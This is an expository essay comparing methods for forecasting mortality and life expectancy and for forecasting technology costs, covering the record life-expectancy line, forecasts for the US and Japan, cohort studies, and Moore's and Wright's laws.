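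Swiss women and men had the same hospitals and medicines, so it seems unlikely that death rates are the right variable for one sex and life expectancy for the other. A simpler explanation is that men's life expectancy rose unusually fast after 1990, as men closed part of the gap with women, and this favored whichever method gave the highest forecast. Smoking is probably part of the reason. In the United States, where men took up cigarettes early and in large numbers, the gap in life expectancy grew from 2.0 years in 1900 to 7.8 in 1975, then shrank to 4.8 by 2010. Arias and colleagues attribute the widening to heart disease and lung cancer among men, largely from smoking. A model fitted to the decades when smoking deaths were rising will underestimate men's later gains, and a more pessimistic model will underestimate them by more.

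The backtest is also limited because its 36 cases cover the same quarter-century and share many causes of death. They are much closer to two or three independent tests than to 36.

The ranking of the measures changes when the longer record is used. For women, the error from extrapolating life expectancy in a straight line rises from 0.67 years to 3.23, by far the worst in the table. This is probably because the straight line extended the early gains from saving children into decades when few child deaths were left to prevent. Survival did best for both sexes on the long record and was never worse than third of the five measures on the short one.

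The result also depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. When Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues scored the models on death rates at each age, extrapolating survival gave smaller errors than extrapolating the death rates themselves, for both women and men, so the best way to forecast one measure may be to extrapolate another.

Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues advise choosing a measure to suit the population and the purpose of the forecast. Life expectancy had the lowest error when they pooled both sexes on the short record (0.79 years, against 0.91 for death rates), but it doesn't show how mortality varies by age. They found death rates more accurate for women in recent decades but too pessimistic for men and over long horizons. Survival gave the best picture of mortality by age, but the method can forecast more people alive at 81 than at 80, though this seldom happened. They warn that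 their comparison covers only simple linear models. The measures could rank differently in models that let *ρ* change over time or let lagging countries catch up.

### Which measure is fundamental?

If backtests can't settle the choice, an argument about causes might. Lee has tentatively argued for extrapolating death rates. A vaccine, a war or a new heart drug changes people's risk of dying at particular ages. Demographers calculate life expectancy from those risks with a highly nonlinear formula, and nothing acts on it directly. On this view, a forecaster should model the risks and calculate life expectancy from them.

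Others point to how straight the trend in life expectancy is. White (2002), in *Longevity Advances in High‐Income Countries, 1955–96*, fitted straight lines to life expectancy, the age-standardized death rate and the logarithm of that rate. (An age-standardized rate averages the rates at all ages with fixed weights, so an aging population doesn't raise it.) Life expectancy gave the best fit in 19 of 21 countries. Also in 2002, Oeppen and Vaupel documented the nearly straight rise in record life expectancy since 1840.

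Both regularities need qualifying. Lee found that record life expectancy for women rose by 0.24 years a year before 1900, 0.27 from 1900 to 1950 and 0.23 from 1950 to 2000. For men, it rose by only 0.15 years a year in the last period. White compared life expectancy with a single averaged death rate, whereas the Lee–Carter model allows death rates at different ages to change at different paces, so White's comparison doesn't directly test Lee's method.

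But death rates are no steadier. Lee plotted the logarithms of Swedish death rates from 1861 to 2000 and found them far from straight, even over the last fifty years. He concluded that his own model works by averaging over very uneven progress. Waldron gives the yearly fall in US death rates at ages 65 and over:

| Period | Yearly fall in death rates, ages 65 and over |
|---|---|
| 1900–1936 | 0.26% |
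| 1936–1954 | 1.49% |
| 1954–1968 | 0.24% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.78% |
| 1982–2000 | 0.47% |

A forecaster who fitted a trend to only the last period would have expected about a quarter as much progress as one who fitted a trend to the period before it.

Lee is probably right about causes, but a forecaster can't use his argument to decide which measure to extrapolate. A causally basic quantity can move erratically, while a summary measure can move smoothly because changes in its parts offset one another. That seems to have happened with life expectancy, as faster progress among the old replaced the gains from saving children. Nobody has a good explanation for the timing of this shift. Lee wrote that he couldn't explain the linear rise in life expectancy or the steady decline in his own index, so he had no reason to expect the linear rise to continue or to stop.

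Death rates also have a practical advantage. A pension agency needs to know how many people will be alive at each age, so a forecaster who extrapolates life expectancy has to add an assumption about the ages at which death rates will fall.

### Three forecasts for the United States in 2030

In the early 2000s, forecasters applied several of these methods to the United States. White extended the trend in life expectancy and got 83.3 years for 2030. The Lee–Carter forecast was about 1.5 years lower. The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, extended trends in death rates by age and cause of death, then adjusted the results by judgment. Their 2004 forecast was 79.5 years, about 3.8 years below White's.

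US life expectancy in 2024 was 79.0 years, the highest on record. The last column shows how fast it would have to rise to reach each forecast.

| Forecast | Life expectancy in 2030 | Gain needed each year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 83.3 | 0.72 |
| Lee–Carter | about 81.8 | 0.47 |
| Social Security, 2004 | 79.5 | 0.08 |

Reaching White's figure now requires gains about three times as fast as the record line's long-run pace, because U.S. life expectancy barely rose between 2014 and 2024. According to CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024*, it peaked just under 79 in 2014, stayed roughly flat for several years, and fell to just under 76.5 in 2021 during the pandemic.

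Figures in CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026) show that the age-adjusted death rate fell by 3.8% in 2024 and life expectancy rose by 0.6 years. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports a further fall in the death rate of 4.6% in 2025, based on provisional data. Dividing that fall by a slope of 0.087 gives a gain in life expectancy of about 0.5 years, and scaling the 2024 gain in proportion gives about 0.7. Life expectancy in 2025 was therefore probably between 79.5 and 79.7, so the country may have reached Social Security's 2030 figure five years early.

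The rebound is a poor guide to the next five years, though. Unintentional injuries, a category that includes most drug overdoses, accounted for 45% of the improvement in 2024, and COVID-19 for another 11%. Those deaths can't keep falling at this pace for long. Andrew Stokes, who studies population health at Boston University, told Scientific American that the recovery gives an appearance of momentum but hides a slowdown that began before the pandemic. If life expectancy rises from 79.6 by 0.16 to 0.21 years annually, it will be about 80.5 in 2030. Social Security's forecast would then be about a year too low, Lee–Carter's 1.3 years too high and White's 2.8 years too high.

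Most of the spread between the three forecasts comes from something other than the choice between life expectancy and death rates. White found that countries behind the average of rich nations tended to catch up, so he raised the projected annual gain in US life expectancy from 0.16 to 0.21 years. Without that adjustment, his forecast, starting from 1996, would have been about 1.7 years lower, or 81.6, almost the same as Lee–Carter's. The US did not catch up. Life expectancy in most other developed countries was in the low to mid-80s in 2024.

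Lee–Carter and Social Security both extended death rates, yet their forecasts differed by 2.3 years. The trustees assumed that death rates at 65 and over would eventually fall by 0.68% a year, compared with an average of 0.91% from 1950 to 2000, because they doubted that the country would again see anything like the arrival of antibiotics or of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. They also projected deaths separately by cause, which can make the forecast decline in total deaths slow down even if the rate of decline for each cause stays constant. Suppose two diseases each kill 500 people per 100,000, and deaths from one fall by 3% a year while deaths from the other stay constant. Total deaths fall by 1.5% in the first year. Fifty years later, the first disease kills only about 110 people per 100,000, and total deaths are falling by 0.5% a year. An expert panel that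 advised the trustees in 2003 raised this objection and recommended dropping the separate projections by cause. The same effect slows the rise in life expectancy in Lee–Carter forecasts, because the method projects a different rate of decline for each age.

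## How life expectancy forecasts have fared, 1928 to 2026

Published forecasts are a harder test than backtests, because anyone who runs a backtest already knows what happened, and that knowledge can influence the choice of method. Demographers have been publishing forecasts of life expectancy, and supposed limits to it, since at least 1928. These were too low for most of the twentieth century, but many published since about 2010 have been too high.

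### The record line

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, identified the highest national female life expectancy for each year from 1840 to 2000. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2000, at almost 85. A straight line fitted to these records rises by 0.243 years per year. Its *r*², the share of the variation the line accounts for, is 0.992. The line for men rises by 0.222 years per year, with an *r*² of 0.980.

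Oeppen and Vaupel wanted official forecasters to extend this line and then judge how far a given country would trail it. The record would reach 100 years in about six decades. US women's life expectancy trailed the record by ten years in 1900, less than one year in 1950 and about five years in 2000. If the gap is between one and ten years in 2070, their life expectancy would be between 92.5 and 101.5 years. The Social Security Administration's 1999 forecast for 2070 was 83.9.

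The line has been too high so far. It rises from almost 85 in 2000 to nearly 91 in 2025. Japanese women still rank first in the world, but their life expectancy in 2025 was 87.33, according to The Star's *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings* (2026). They have gained about 0.1 years per year since 2000, less than half the old pace. By the *ρ*/*θ* rule, that means death rates fell by about 0.9% a year instead of 2.1%. The shortfall of three and a half years is large compared with past deviations, since an *r*² of 0.992 implies that the yearly records typically lay about one year from the line.

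The line follows whichever country leads, and the leader has changed many times. Norway, New Zealand and Iceland have all held the record. If new leaders keep overtaking old ones, the record can climb in a straight line even while every country slows down. Ronald Lee and Juha Alho both raise this problem in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006). They argue that leading countries tend to bend away from the line eventually, so a forecaster who puts a country on the line and leaves it there will overshoot. Tommy Bengtsson, who edited the volume, suggests this happens because countries that catch up quickly have relatively few old people, who have survived harsher conditions and may have more medical care per head. That advantage disappears as the country ages. Japanese women have now led for 41 consecutive years, so since the mid-1980s the record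 has been the trend of one country.

### Limits that did not hold

Oeppen and Vaupel's second argument for the line was that experts had a terrible record of predicting its end. In 1928 Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate each age group could reach with the knowledge of the time. Those rates gave a life expectancy of 64.75 years for both sexes, when the US figure was about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Maori women was already 65.93 in 1921.

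In 1990 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and two colleagues used a similar method. They wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless researchers learned to control aging itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel collected the limits published from 1928 to 1990 and found that life expectancy had passed all of them, on average five years after publication.

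Another of Olshansky's 1990 limits has roughly held for 35 years, although one from the same work was exceeded within six. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, he concluded that average life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85 years. Life expectancy for women has passed 85 in several countries, but the simple average of the figures for Japanese women and men was 84.3 in 2025. No other country in that year's ranking can have averaged above 85, since none had a figure above 86.6 for women or 82.52 for men. Hong Kong, which has the world's longest-lived population according to Scientific American, may be an exception.

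The broken limits are good evidence that experts are bad at judging how low death rates can go, but weaker evidence that the line will continue. This is because a limit can turn out to be a few years too low even if progress is slowing.

### How straight was the line?

An *r*² of 0.992 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it looks, because many curves would score as high. For example, if the yearly gain in life expectancy doubled between 1840 and 1920 and then returned to its starting value by 2000, a straight line fitted to that curve would have an *r*² of 0.998. The statistic is high mostly because life expectancy rose a great deal over 160 years.

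Lee tested the line more directly. He had expected record life expectancy to follow an S-shape, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He fitted a cubic curve, which can bend this way, to the women's records, and each of its terms was statistically significant. On the fitted curve, the yearly gain more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925 and then fell substantially. But a 25-year moving average of the gains was too irregular to settle the matter, and he thought one could argue for either a straight line or an S-shape. A cubic is also least reliable at the ends of the data, where the bending matters most to a forecaster.

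Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, added more data, extended the record back to 1750 and concluded that several line segments should replace the single line. In *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, they linked the changes in pace to changes in what was improving health. Life expectancy rose faster while societies were bringing infectious diseases under control than later, when most progress came from treating and preventing heart disease. They thought life expectancy could reach 100, but that nobody could know whether or when it would, because that depended on innovations that did not yet exist. Twenty more years of data have fit the segmented version better, at least for Japan.

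### Official forecasts and assumption drag

Government statisticians mostly made the same mistake as Dublin. A survey cited by Oeppen and Vaupel covered forecasts from 13 European Union countries in the early and middle 1990s. All 13 assumed that progress would slow, and ten assumed that life expectancy would stop rising by a set date. *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy* (Keilman, 2018) reports that Norway's 1990 forecast held death rates constant after 2010, and Denmark's 1997 forecast did so after 2012.

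The errors were large. Keilman looked at forecasts of men's life expectancy in 2000 from Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Those made in the early 1970s put it at 70 to 72 years, and those made in the late 1990s put it at about 76. Between 1993 and 2018, Norway raised its forecast for men in 2050 from 79 to 87 years.

Forecasters in the 1970s had just seen two decades in which men's life expectancy barely rose, and in some countries fell. They projected that this stagnation would continue and missed the drop in deaths from heart disease that followed. In 1978 William Ascher described the same habit among birth rate forecasters, who relied on the latest data and gave too little weight to the long-term trend. This tendency is known as *assumption drag*.

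Keilman suspected that forecasters were still too timid in 2018 and extended the trend in their revisions. If Norway's statisticians keep raising their 2050 forecast for men by eight years every 25 years, it will reach 97. Keilman thought the true figure would be closer to 97 than to the official forecast of 87. But men's life expectancy was 81 at the time. To reach 97 by 2050, it would have to rise by half a year per year, and death rates would have to fall by more than 4% a year. Even reaching 92, the midpoint, would take a gain of 0.34 years per year, about one and a half times the pace of the record line for men. Revisions that big come from correcting an old mistake, and they should stop once forecasters have corrected it.

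In the United Kingdom, forecast errors have already changed direction. *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), a review by the UK Government Actuary's Department, reports that forecasters in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s repeatedly underestimated progress at older ages, particularly for men. They adjusted, but around 2011 progress slowed sharply because most of the easier gains against heart disease and stroke had already come. Forecasts were too high even before COVID-19. Assumption drag can therefore also make forecasts too high, because forecasters who have adjusted to fast gains continue to expect them for some time after they end.

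UK forecasts now extend death rates. The ONS, advised by a panel of experts, assumes that death rates at most ages will fall by 1.1% a year from 2047, down from the 1.2% it had used since 2010. Its high and low variants use 1.5% and 0.5%. With a slope of 0.087, these rates would raise life expectancy at birth by about 1.3 years per decade in the main projection, 1.7 in the high one and 0.6 in the low one. Even the high variant is well below the 2.4 years per decade of the record line. The actuaries warn that the true range of outcomes is probably much wider than the variants suggest. The choice matters to the government, which backs about £1.3 trillion of public service pension promises.

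Fitting the longest available record may not always be best, as three forecasts for Japan illustrate. All three are for the average of women and men.

| Forecast | Method | Predicted life expectancy | Yearly gain needed from 84.3 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese government, 1997 | Official projection | 82.95 in 2050 | None; already passed |
| Tuljapurkar and colleagues, 2000 | Death rates, trend since 1950 | 90.91 in 2050 (90% range 87.64 to 94.18) | 0.26 |
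| Olshansky and colleagues, 2001 | Death rates, trend of 1985–1995 | 85 in 2035 | 0.07 |

Life expectancy passed the official forecast at least 25 years early. Oeppen and Vaupel had cited that forecast as an example of official pessimism. They preferred the one by Shripad Tuljapurkar and colleagues, which now looks too high. Reaching even the bottom of its 90% range would require life expectancy to rise by 0.13 years per year, slightly faster than it has risen for Japanese women since 2000. *Letter to the Editor on Olshansky, Carnes and Desesquelles* (Lee 2001) describes the last forecast in the table, which extrapolated from only ten years of falling death rates. Oeppen and Vaupel criticized this forecast for using so short a period. It has come closest so far, although Japan will probably reach a life expectancy of 85 some years earlier than forecast.

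These results come from only one country, and a ten-year trend would have produced a very poor forecast in 1970. The two forecasts that extended death rates used the same kind of variable but were still far apart because they were fitted to different years.

### Olshansky's second look

In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues returned to the subject in *Nature Aging*. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They asked whether "radical life extension", which they defined as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year, was still happening anywhere. According to a summary by the physician Peter Attia, only South Korea in the 2010s and Hong Kong in the 1990s met that standard. In eight of the ten populations, the gain in the 2010s was below 0.2 years per year.

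The definition's threshold of 0.3 years of life expectancy gained per year is higher than the trend Olshansky was disputing, the record line, which rises by no more than about a quarter of a year per year. UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years over the study period. That is about 0.22 years per year, which is close to the record line. The slow gains of the 2010s are therefore much better evidence against the trend than the failure to reach 0.3, and the pandemic can't explain them because it came later.

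Olshansky and colleagues also calculated how far death rates at every age would have to fall to add one year to life expectancy. Raising it from 82 to 83 for Japanese men would take a 9.5% cut, and raising it from 88 to 89 for Japanese women would take a 20.3% cut. They argue that each added year now requires a larger cut than it did thirty years ago.

The figure for men is about what the Gompertz rule predicts for one added year, and the figure for women is about twice as large. Vaupel estimated that halving death rates after 50 would add six years to Swedish women's life expectancy, which works out to a cut of about 11% for one year. Rounding may explain much of the difference. Japanese women's life expectancy is nearer 87.3 than 88, so reaching 89 means adding almost 1.7 years, which would need a cut of about 18% at the Swedish rate.

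A 20.3% cut in death rates would take a little over eight years at Japan's past pace of 2.7% a year, and the men's cut would take less than four. That timing depends on death rates still being able to fall that fast, and in the 2010s they mostly didn't.

Olshansky's team also considered what would happen if radical life extension continued. A gain of 0.3 years per year for 75 years would bring Japanese women's life expectancy to about 110, with 70% of them living to 100, around one in five living past 120, and 6% reaching 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that he hoped readers would find these scenarios ridiculous. But the share reaching 150 provides little evidence about the trend, because it depends on an assumption about ages with no data. If Gompertz's law holds and the schedule of death rates moves up by 22.5 years, a 150-year-old would have today's death rate for age 127 or 128,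 which nobody has ever reached.

In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, several researchers replied to the paper. Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called it a compelling account of the recent past. He bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 was already alive, and said that the paper "changes nothing about our bet", since both men had always agreed that only a breakthrough against aging could decide it. Aubrey de Grey accepted the data but complained that the title called such breakthroughs implausible without giving any reason. William Mair, who studies aging at Harvard, argued in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that data from 1990 to 2019 can't show whether human aging can be slowed, because no treatment with that goal was in use during those years.

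Olshansky largely agrees. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on aging. So the two sides disagree less about biology than about what an extrapolation already includes. Oeppen and Vaupel see the record line as the result of many unforeseen innovations, and extending it assumes that more will come at the usual rate. Olshansky argues that those innovations all postponed particular diseases and that this kind of progress is running out. A forecaster can accept his account and still expect some unforeseen progress. In the 1960s many people thought that the decline of infectious disease had used up the potential for longer lives, just before deaths from heart disease began to fall.

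### Counting by year of birth

A war or an epidemic can make period life expectancy fluctuate even while successive generations live steadily longer, so it is hard to tell whether the recent slowdown is temporary. Andrade and colleagues therefore looked at cohort life expectancy in 23 rich countries with low death rates. In the leading country, women's cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that trend continues, it will reach 100 for women born in 1980.

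They then used six methods to forecast the remaining death rates of women born from 1939 to 2000. Two of them, the Lee–Carter model and a method that extends the distribution of deaths, also appeared in the comparison of five mortality measures. The other four are the United Nations' 2024 projections, a model that fits smooth curves to death rates while constraining their shape (CP-splines), and two methods that work directly with birth cohorts.

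Andrade and colleagues also tested every method except the United Nations' on women born from 1919 to 1938. They set aside the data on these women's later lives, forecast it with each method, and compared the forecasts with the real figures. The table gives the results for the leading country.

| Method | Years gained per birth year | Average gap below the straight line, born 1939–1958 | Average error in the backtest, born 1919–1938 |
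|---|---|---|---|
| CP-splines | 0.29 | 2.75 years | 0.36 years |
| C-STAD (cohort method) | 0.28 | 2.98 | 0.92 |
| Lee–Carter | 0.27 | 3.01 | 2.37 |
| Distribution of deaths | 0.24 | 2.85 | 2.06 |
| United Nations | 0.23 | 4.31 | not tested |
| Linear Lee–Carter (cohort method) | 0.22 | 3.62 | 1.53 |

All six methods predict that gains will slow, by 37% to 52% overall and by 44% to 58% in the median country. No group of women born up to 2000 reaches a life expectancy of 100 in any forecast. Extending the straight line would give women born in 2000 a life expectancy of about 109, while the forecast gains imply roughly 94 to 99.

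There is some reason to doubt the Lee–Carter result. In the backtest, the model's forecast was 2.37 years too low, which is 79% of the 3.01-year gap between its current forecast and the straight line. If it is making the same mistake again, most of that gap will disappear. CP-splines were off by only 0.36 years, or 13% of their gap, and their errors went in both directions. They also predict the smallest slowdown of the six, so the best-supported slowdown in the leading country is closer to a third than a half.

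The slowdown also looks different in the period measure. When few people die young, a steady period gain of *r* years per year produces a cohort gain of *r*/(1 − *r*) per birth year. A cohort gain of 0.29 corresponds to a period gain of about 0.22 years per year, and a cohort gain of 0.22 to about 0.18, which is not far below the record line's 0.24. The conversion is rough for women born in 1939, when child deaths were still common enough to matter, but it suggests that a forecast of sharply slower gains across generations can be compatible with fairly ordinary gains from year to year.

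To find the source of the slowdown, Andrade and colleagues split the gains by age for Switzerland, which is often the leading country in their forecasts. The last column shows what would happen if death rates fell twice as fast as the CP-splines method predicts.

| Ages | Yearly gain, born 1900–1938 | Yearly gain, born 1939–2000 | With future progress doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
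| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Children under 5 account for 54% of the slowdown, and everyone under 20 for 70%. The youngest people in the study had already turned 20, so these parts of the slowdown are recorded rather than forecast, and no future treatment can change them. In the main forecast, progress among people over 60 barely slows and accounts for only 5% of the slowdown. If future progress were twice as fast, people over 60 would contribute nearly twice as much as in the earlier generations, but life expectancy would still rise by only 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for those generations.

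The result depends on the years chosen for comparison. Women born between 1900 and 1938 lived through an exceptional fall in child deaths, so life expectancy gains in almost any later generation would look slow by comparison. Andrade and colleagues also stress that their work is not evidence for or against a biological limit to lifespan, and they make no prediction for people born after 2000.

### Europe's leading regions

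Some regions are far ahead of their national average, and they may show how much further life expectancy can rise. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracks life expectancy in 450 regions of 13 western European countries from 1992 to 2019. The table shows average gains in days per year. For comparison, the record line rises by 89 days a year for women and 81 for men.

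| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2000–09 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2000–09 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in each year | 64 | 85 | 96 | 56 | 45 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| All regions | 101 | 100 | 65 | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 | 94 | 75 | 39 |

Until about 2005, the regions with the lowest life expectancy were catching up. Their progress then slowed, and by the end of the period they were gaining less than the leading regions. Bonnet and colleagues see the steadier gains of the leading regions as a sign that human life expectancy hasn't reached its limit. The table supports this view for men, since the leading regions have gained at roughly the same pace as the record line. The support is weaker for women, because even the highest region gained only about half as much per year as the record line, and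 the gains of the top tenth of regions fell by a third in the 2010s.

The leading regions change over time, as the record-holding countries do. Life expectancy gains have slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s, and the trend at the top looks steady only because other regions have replaced them. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place to first in male life expectancy between 2005 and 2019. Such a rise may partly reflect who lives there, since places with many highly skilled jobs attract people who tend to be healthier.

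Most of the general slowdown came from people aged 55 to 74. Women's chance of dying between those ages fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s and by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. For men the decline slowed from 2.0% to 1.2%. Progress at ages 35 to 54 and 75 to 84 was much steadier. In parts of Germany the chance of dying between 55 and 74 rose. Bonnet and colleagues link the rise to smoking among women in the west and to the upheaval after reunification among men in the east. This part of the slowdown could reverse, because death rates at these ages are still far from zero and kept falling in northern Italy and Switzerland.

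### Looking inside the total

Record life expectancy kept rising in a nearly straight line because faster progress among older people made up for the shrinking gains from saving children. Japanese women aged 65, for example, could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 by the early 2000s. The trend in the total therefore did not show that one of its main sources of growth, falling child mortality, was nearly exhausted.

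A forecaster can split life expectancy gains by age and estimate how much each age group could still add. Olshansky and colleagues calculated that preventing all deaths before age 50 in the ten populations they studied would add only 1 to 1.5 years to life expectancy. At the pace at which record life expectancy has risen, that is four to six years of progress. Any further gains would have to come from lower mortality after age 50.

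This limit is safer than Dublin's, although Dublin also worked through the ages one at a time. No country can save more young people than would otherwise die, whereas Dublin had to guess how far medicine could lower death rates that were still well above zero. For people over 50, forecasters have no such limit to rely on, so they still have to extend the trend in death rates and choose which years to fit. For Japan, that choice alone accounted for the difference between a forecast of 85 in 2035 and one of 91 in 2050.

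## Forecasting a technology by its cost, its performance or its deployment

Death rates and life expectancy summarize the same deaths, so a demographer can calculate one from the other. Technology forecasters often have to choose between measures of different things. The price of a solar panel, the number of panels made last year and the total already on roofs come from separate data, and inferring one from another requires a theory of how they are linked.

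Solar power has long records of cost, performance and deployment. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated that the price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021; published in *Joule* in 2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by 44% a year for thirty years. The table uses these two figures, with energy supplied standing in for total installed capacity.

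| Trend variable | What "the trend continues" means | Solar power's past rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost against time | Same percentage fall every year (Moore's law) | 10% cheaper a year |
| Cost against cumulative production | Same percentage fall with every doubling of all units ever made (Wright's law) | About 18% cheaper per doubling |
| Performance at a fixed cost | Same percentage rise every year | 11% more watts per dollar a year |
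| Annual additions | Either the same number every year or the same percentage rise | About 44% more a year |
| Total installed | Same percentage rise every year until the market is full | About 44% more a year |

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and researchers now use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage a year. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of building airplanes. The graph of this relationship is a *learning curve*, and the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles is the *learning rate*.

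Watts per dollar is the reciprocal of dollars per watt, so if one changes by a constant percentage each year, so does the other. But a fall in cost is equivalent to a gain in performance only where quantity can substitute for quality. When the price of solar panels halves, the same money buys two panels and twice the power, whereas two half-price chess programs don't play twice as well as one.

### Where Moore's law and Wright's law part

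Under Moore's law, cost = *a* · e^(−*mt*), where *t* is time and *m* is the yearly rate of decline. Under Wright's law, cost = *b* · *X*^(−*w*), where *X* is cumulative production. If cumulative production grows exponentially, *X* = *c* · e^(*gt*), and putting this into Wright's formula gives

cost = *b* · *c*^(−*w*) · e^(−*wgt*).

This is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. So as long as production grows by a steady percentage, nobody can tell the two laws apart from costs alone.

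Suppose the learning rate is 20%, so that *w* = 0.32, and output doubles every two years. Cumulative production then also doubles every two years, and cost falls by 20% every two years, or 10.6% a year, which is close to solar power's actual record. If growth then slows so that output doubles only every six years, Moore's law still forecasts a 10.6% annual decline in cost, but under Wright's law the decline eventually settles at 20% every six years, or 3.7% a year. The decline slows gradually because annual output is at first still large compared with cumulative production.

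| Years after the slowdown | Total ever made | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 4 | 64 | 51 |
| 12 | 10 | 48 | 26 |
| 18 | 22 | 37 | 13 |

Even if output stopped growing altogether, cumulative production would rise about fivefold in twelve years and cost would fall by 41%.

The laws also suggest different policies. If making more panels makes them cheaper, a government can bring the price down by subsidizing them, whereas under Moore's law it may as well wait for the price to fall. Data on cost and production alone can't show which law is right, because lower prices also increase sales and therefore production. Way and colleagues treat production as a stand-in for the direct causes of lower costs, such as research spending, which are harder to measure.

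A learning rate of 20% is realistic outside energy too. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, found that a 1% rise in the total payload ever sent to space was associated with a 0.34% fall in the launch cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling. But the forecaster also has to decide which units to count. Suppose factories have made 99 electrolyzers (machines that make hydrogen from water) of older kinds and one of a new kind. If they then make seven more of the new kind, experience with that kind doubles three times, and at a 20% learning rate its cost should fall by 49%. If all kinds are counted together, experience grows by only 7%, and the cost should fall by about 2%. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of real electrolyzers, found that defensible choices of this sort give materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate.

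### What the backtests found

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested six formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminum, transistors and solar power. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each technology, and made forecasts with every formula from each past year in turn.

Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that used only annual production, on the theory that larger factories produce at lower cost, was slightly less accurate at short range. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

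The two laws nearly tied because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and under that condition they coincide. The data therefore contain few cases that could separate them. Wright's law also had an advantage in the test, because Nagy and colleagues scored it on the cost at a given level of cumulative production, while someone making a real forecast has to predict production as well. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. When Moore's law missed by a lot, Wright's law usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction.

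Farmer and Lafond left out production and asked how large the error is likely to be when cost is forecast from time alone. They took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years and extended it from the latest observation, whereas Nagy and colleagues had fitted a line to the whole record. On 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond's method gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

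If yearly changes are random shocks around a steady trend, the average squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* yearly changes, grows roughly in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The *τ* term is the accumulated effect of the shocks. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misestimating the trend, and the error this causes grows with every year of extrapolation. With *m* = 5 yearly changes and a horizon of *τ* = 20 years, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from a bad estimate of the trend. With sixteen changes, the second term falls to 25. Real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but they were larger than independent shocks would produce, because good years for a technology tend to follow other good years. Forecasts improved steadily as Farmer and Lafond used more history, up to the sixteen changes they could test properly. For Japanese life expectancy,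 by contrast, the forecast fitted to ten recent years has come closest.

Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond also chose the technologies for the test with some hindsight. They started with 66 and kept the ones whose costs had clearly fallen over the full record, which removed nuclear power, corn and crude oil. A forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known which to remove, so the test probably makes extrapolation look a little safer than it is.

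For solar panels, their method gives a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013. It gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the 2030 price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and a 5% chance that it will be higher than in 2013.

### Experts against trend lines

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies from expert surveys with forecasts from four models that extrapolated costs over either time or deployment. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies.

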